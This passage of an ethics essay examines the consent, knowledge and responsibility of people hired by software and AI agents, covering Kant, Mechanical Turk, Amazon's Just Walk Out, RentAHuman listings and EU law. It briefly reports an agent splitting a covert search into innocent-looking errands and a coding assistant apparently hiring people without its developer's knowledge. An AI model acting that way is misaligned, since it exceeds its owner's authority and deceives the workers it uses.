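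Even a valid delegation can bring back Kant's problem. If the moderator lets the program remove "clear threats" without asking her, the program has to judge whether Reed's post is one, much as the travel planner had to infer which steps counted as payments. She could instead let it hide any post for up to two hours and make the permanent removals herself. Software can check the two-hour limit without interpreting anything.

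## Responsibility, consent and the treatment of people used as components

A newspaper needs Councillor Reed's permission to print his address because the address is his. The consent of the worker who judges a post about him matters too, because the program uses her time and judgement. Whether that use wrongs her depends largely on what she knew when she agreed and what would have happened if she had refused.

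### Using people and merely using them

Kant held that people must use humanity, their own or anyone else's, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time and usually do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of a restaurant, where waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get a meal.

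Philosophers disagree about when using a person becomes using them merely as a means. In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), Kleingeld argues that on Kant's view, someone uses another person merely as a means if he uses her for his own ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent. Her consent is genuine only if she knows what end she would serve, how he plans to use her and what this will require of her. Consent obtained through deceit or manipulation is not genuine. Kleingeld's evidence includes Kant's remarks on hiring servants. Kant told his students that the servant "must also will it", and the servant may later withdraw his consent and end the contract.

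The condition applies to the person who uses someone else. Kleingeld imagines a dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner happens to approve, but the dictator still fails the condition because she would have gone ahead without his approval. A requester who would skip asking workers if the software let him fails similarly, even if they are all glad to help. When an AI agent makes the call, the condition applies to the people who gave the agent its goal and the power to hire, whatever one thinks of the agent itself.

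Suppose that three workers receive the same request, to photograph the cars parked in a certain street at nine in the evening for $10.

The first learns from the listing that a residents' association is counting cars for a parking application. The listing names someone she can contact, and nothing happens if she ignores the request. The association uses her as a means, but not merely as a means, even if the work is dull and she is doing it only for the money.

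The second worker sees only the street and the time, and nobody answers her questions. The requester may be counting cars or trying to find out where a particular person spends the night. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes how an agent could split such a search into ordinary-looking errands for different people, each of whom would see only one piece. The worker's agreement to take a photograph does not cover helping someone follow a person. Kleingeld adds that, for Kant, the person who consents also has duties, such as not becoming an accomplice in deception, and a worker cannot fulfil such a duty if the requester hides what she is contributing to.

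The third worker knows the purpose, but the marketplace counts every refusal against her rating. She has completed 45 of her last 50 requests, or 90 per cent, which is the lowest rating most requesters accept. If she declines this one, she will have completed 45 of 51, or 88 per cent, and will lose access to most other work. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats a mugging as a typical case of mere use, because the victim hands over money to avoid a harm that the mugger threatens. The rating penalty is far milder, but it also gets her agreement by threatening a harm. Going without the $10 is not a harm of this kind, because she had no claim to the money before she accepted.

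Kleingeld's conditions don't settle whether poverty alone can invalidate consent. A worker with no other income may feel unable to refuse even the first request, although the association did nothing to make her poor. A requester can also meet the conditions, and so avoid using workers merely as means, but still wrong them, for example by treating them with contempt. He may also wrong them by paying very little because he knows they are desperate.

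### How much a worker needs to know

A strict requirement that people know the end they serve would rule out too much ordinary work, since a bricklayer may not know who will live in the house. But visitors who typed a word into reCAPTCHA often did not know they were transcribing a book, so on Kleingeld's account the operators used them for that purpose without genuine consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which lost hikers secretly follow a stranger who knows the way down a mountain. They use his knowledge and deny him the choice whether to help, but some philosophers find it implausible that they wrong him. One proposal is to count such use as wrong only if he had a right to make the choice. Deciding when someone has that right is difficult and requires a theory of rights, but the proposal fits the examples. The reCAPTCHA visitor had to type something to prove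 that she was human, so the transcription took little extra effort and endangered nobody. The worker outside a stranger's house has a much stronger claim to know what the task is for.

A requester should therefore tell a worker more about a task when it could do more harm to her or to other people. A worker can consent to not knowing everything, as volunteers do in experiments that would fail if they knew the hypothesis. But she has to know that the requester is withholding something, and roughly what kind of information it is.

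### People as parts of a service

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had a different complaint. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned against organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings. He thought it degrading to chain a man to an oar as a source of power, and almost as degrading to give him a repetitive factory job that uses a tiny fraction of his mind. Consent does not answer this complaint, because even if the first worker agreed freely, with full information, to photograph parked cars all day every day, Wiener would still object to the waste of her abilities.

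Lilly Irani, who studied Mechanical Turk while helping to run a website for its workers, writes that the service gave requesters little reason to think about those workers. Amazon's chief executive had presented it as "human-as-a-service". Requesters could reject an answer and still keep it without paying. The terms classed workers as contractors, who were not covered by minimum wage laws. Irani argues that the system treated people as "fungible cognition", that is, thinking a requester can get equally well from anyone. A worker who complained, or left because the pay was too low, had almost no effect on how the system ran.

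One large requester, Dahn Tamir, told Irani that reading a worker's e-mail cost more than he had paid the worker. At $20 an hour, a manager who spends three minutes on a complaint about a five-cent answer costs $1, or 20 times the price of the answer. Another requester told Irani that the messages were still useful as a sign of how well the company's algorithms were managing workers. A worker who complained that a rejection was unfair was therefore giving the company data about its system, but probably got no reply.

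Workers on such marketplaces choose their hours and tasks, need no interview and can stop when they like, which may be worth more than higher pay to someone who cares for a child or cannot leave home. An Amazon executive argued that requesters could not discriminate by race or gender because they knew so little about workers. In all employment, one person serves another's ends, often without seeing the finished product. JURIST quotes an American labour newspaper of 1848, which held that whoever sells her labour sells herself. If that is an objection, it applies to nearly every job, so it cannot show that answering a program is worse than working in an office.

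The worst human calls differ from ordinary employment in how many protections are missing at once. An office clerk may also do a small part of a job whose purpose she barely understands, but she can usually ask a colleague about it, and her employer cannot take her finished work and then decide not to pay. Flexibility also depends on whether tasks are available and whether people are allowed to take them. The JURIST author thinks RentAHuman could be an extraordinary opportunity for people who have few other ways to earn foreign income, but learned on signing up from Iran that paid tasks were not available there.

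### Services that look automatic

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri named their book *Ghost Work* (2019) after the human labour hidden behind services that appear automatic. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and software cannot match his new photograph to the one on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who decides whether they show the same man. If she says yes, he can start driving, and neither he nor his passenger learns that she was involved.

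Amazon's Just Walk Out became the best-known disputed case. Shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave, and a system of cameras and sensors works out what to charge them. In April 2024, widely shared reports claimed that people in India had been acting as remote cashiers, watching shoppers on video. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) explained that these reports had distorted the publication's own story from the year before. According to that story, over 1,000 people in India were working on the system for Amazon in mid-2022, and their work included labelling footage to train it and checking some purchases. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* (2024), which discloses its publisher's tie to Amazon's board, cites The Information's figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50.

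Amazon (2024) denied that the technology relied on people watching remotely, and wrote that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". It also disputed the reported number of workers in India, but acknowledged to The Information that they validated some transactions. A spokesman quoted by Entrepreneur said this happened in "a small minority" of shopping visits, when the technology could not determine what someone had taken. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon executive, told GeekWire that human involvement had steadily fallen as the algorithms improved.

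Much of the dispute comes from confusing two jobs. Some workers label old footage to help train the system, but the finished system does not call on them when it charges a shopper. Others check the recording when the system cannot work out a purchase, and these checks are human calls. Amazon's denial about live video is compatible with many such checks. The figure of 700 per 1,000 and the phrase "a small minority" may also both be true, because they describe different years and one visit could need several reviews. In its statements, Amazon gives no number showing how far the share had fallen by 2024. The company announced in January 2026 that it would close its Go and Fresh stores, but it still offers the technology to other retailers, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores* (2026).

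Hiding the human work in a system can wrong people if customers believe that only software is involved. A restaurant can keep its cooks out of sight without wronging anyone, because diners know that somebody is cooking. A shopper who accepts cameras may object to a stranger reviewing the footage. A retailer who buys the system may underestimate its running costs, since 700 reviews per 1,000 sales is between 14 and 35 times the target. If hardly anyone knows that the reviewers exist, their pay and conditions get little public attention.

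### What RentAHuman's listings ask for

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, advertises itself as a way for AI agents to hire people. Its website invites customers to "Give your AI a body". Agents can post jobs through MCP or an API, and people can post them through the website. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* (2026) reported early listings that included $100 to hold a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing, and an errand to collect a package. Some requests are for judgements, such as restaurant reviews or comparisons between designs, but most are for errands or online actions.

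The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and later reported more than 787,000 profiles on its website. These are the platform's own totals, and a profile does not show that anyone has worked or been paid. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings that were public on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7 per cent) had come through programmatic channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The channel does not reliably identify AI requesters, because a person can use the API and software can operate the website through a browser. Some accounts were almost certainly automated, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

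RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including every one posted through a programmatic channel, so workers could not tell from the label whether a person or software was asking. Sometimes the person whose software posted a job may not have known about it. Seven software and design jobs came from an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a developer's assistant could hire people without her noticing. In that case, nobody would have thought to make the hiring conditional on the worker's informed consent.

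The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, but Mehta and Deshkumar are inconsistent about how many the requesters filled. Their text mentions 295 filled places, about 2.4 per cent, but also treats 295 as the number of listings with someone hired, and a table gives the rate as 0.8 per cent. They also report two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. If requesters filled 295 places, there were more than 100 applications per filled place on either total. The platform's records may have missed some hiring, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no filled places.

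Some of the work may have gone unpaid. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. This was a single test, but it shows how a requester could get applicants to do a small task before owing them anything.

The researchers also found listings for help with fraud, gathering information about places or people, and faking popularity on social media. Their table of such abuse adds up to 35 listings, but their screening rules supposedly caught 51, so abusive listings made up between 12 and 17 per cent of the total.

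YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at what workers would have to do and reveal. Of the 981 listings collected on 31 May, 779 advertised an actual task. Among the requirements were:

| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photographs | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
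| Use of an external account, such as a social media account | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

Requesters had already cancelled 404 of these listings, and the study did not observe what workers sent. It also did not separate proof from the task itself, so a photograph may have been the work requested rather than proof of it. Still, a worker who considers only the price will underestimate what some tasks demand, and she cannot genuinely consent without knowing those demands. Proof of identity also removes the protection that anonymity gave workers on Mechanical Turk, because requesters who know a worker's identity can discriminate.

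Of the listings that the platforms' data linked to an agent or a bot, 75.0 per cent involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent of those labelled human. But the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and presents it as a hypothesis. Only one of the 981 listings came from another marketplace, Human Pages, and a third site had none. Both sites were still nearly empty in August. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from one young company, and it gives little indication of how agents might hire people elsewhere.

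### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone is designed to absorb the force of a crash and protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Here the person protects the machine and the reputation of the company that built it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and many accounts blamed them for what followed. They had made mistakes, but the panel had given them a misleading picture of the plant.

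A worker who answers software's requests for human judgement risks the same treatment. Just before the Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, a worker in Michigan told it that the bus's signals were off. "Human error" would be an easy and possibly correct explanation, but a fair judgement of that worker would depend on how clear the image was, how many other questions were waiting, and whether the form allowed "I can't tell" as an answer.

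Before a worker can fairly take full responsibility for an answer, several things have to be true:

- She knows what the program will do with it.
- She has the information, skill and time that the question needs.
- She can give the answer she believes, including that she doesn't know or that the program should stop, and the program acts on it.
- She loses no pay or standing by doing so.

Suppose a payments program sends a reviewer 60 transfers an hour, and a proper check takes four minutes, so she can properly check only 15. If she approves the other 45 to keep up, the company can truthfully claim that a person approved every transfer, and it has someone to blame when one is fraudulent. She should report that the pace is impossible, and she is responsible for the 15 she had time to check. The people who set the pace bear most of the responsibility for the rest.

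These conditions do not excuse everything. A reviewer who has a clear image and plenty of time but presses "yes" without looking deserves blame for the result. So does a worker who accepts a job that openly involves impersonating someone, because she can see that her own part is dishonest even if she doesn't know the requester's whole plan.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody knew enough about what was happening. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, as JURIST notes, and an agent with a broad goal could produce an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw. If the worker saw only a harmless errand, neither person knew of anything unlawful, but the worker is the one witnesses saw outside the house. JURIST draws on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who argued that responsibility should depend on actual control, not paperwork. By that standard, the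 owner is more responsible than the worker because he let the agent hire strangers without reading what it asked them to do.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy was Turkopticon, which Irani built with Six Silberman. It let workers on Mechanical Turk review requesters and showed the reviews next to the available tasks, so workers could find out beforehand who paid promptly and who rejected good work. Without it, requesters kept records on workers, but workers knew almost nothing about requesters. Turkopticon could not make requesters pay, though, and workers who needed the money might still accept tasks from badly rated requesters.

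Reviews also need to be attached to a stable identity. The account that posted 20 listings on RentAHuman used three names. If reviews had been attached to the displayed name, a worker who saw one name could have missed complaints made under the other two. A marketplace would have to attach reviews to a verified person or company, and to every agent acting for it.

Mehta and Deshkumar propose that platforms disclose whether the requester is a person or an AI system, and warn workers about risky kinds of task. They also want money held in escrow by a third party to stay locked until the requester pays the worker or formally rejects the work. That would have helped the researcher who followed the Instagram page. But the second worker would learn very little from the label "AI agent" alone, and more from a sentence about the task's purpose and the name of someone responsible for it.

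A requester can lie about the purpose, and a worker who sees one errand has no way to check. The platform can compare all the listings from one account and might notice that several concern the same person, but an agent could spread its errands over several accounts. Simple screening rules also have limits. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven rules produced only one false alarm on 303 listings, but they wrote the rules after studying those same listings, and a dishonest requester can change the wording. YeckehZaare's automatic rules found only 10.4 per cent of the listings that asked for proof of identity, so a platform that relied on such rules to warn workers would miss most of these listings.

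A right to refuse must let workers decline a task without losing standing, which would have protected the third worker. A right to appeal is more expensive. Suppose a requester buys 10,000 answers at five cents each and rejects 200 of them, saving $10. If workers appeal 50 of the rejections and each appeal takes three minutes of the $20-an-hour manager's time, the requester spends $50 reviewing $2.50 of pay. Paying for all 200 answers would save him money, but always doing so would attract people who type nonsense.

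A marketplace could instead pay for rejected answers automatically until a worker has an unusual number of them, and have a person hear her case before it blocks her or lowers her rating. The worker has far more at stake in that decision than in a five-cent answer, and far fewer such cases would need a hearing.

The law offers firmer protection to some workers, but courts disagree about whom it covers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled so much of their work. An appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, according to a JURIST commentary. The commentary argues that an algorithm's exact instructions strengthen the case for treating someone as an employee. That argument could help a worker who follows a detailed script for an agent, but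 it would be less help to someone who runs a single errand. In either case, the agent cannot be the employer, because it has no legal identity.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand reasons and a review. She can also demand an explanation if an automated system refuses to pay her.

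The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so a worker's enforceable rights depend on where she works. It covers platforms that organise people's work, but a site like RentAHuman could argue that it only displays advertisements. The directive also does not require the requester to reveal the purpose of a task, which the second worker most needed to know.

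The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, disregarding their output and stopping them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for holding someone responsible fairly. A company that gave its reviewer 60 transfers an hour would have difficulty claiming that it had supported her.

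The duty applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include some that allocate work according to people's behaviour or evaluate their performance, but not every agent that posts an errand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until the duties apply, a reviewer in Europe who has too many cases to check must rely mainly on her contract, national employment law and her employer's willingness to listen.
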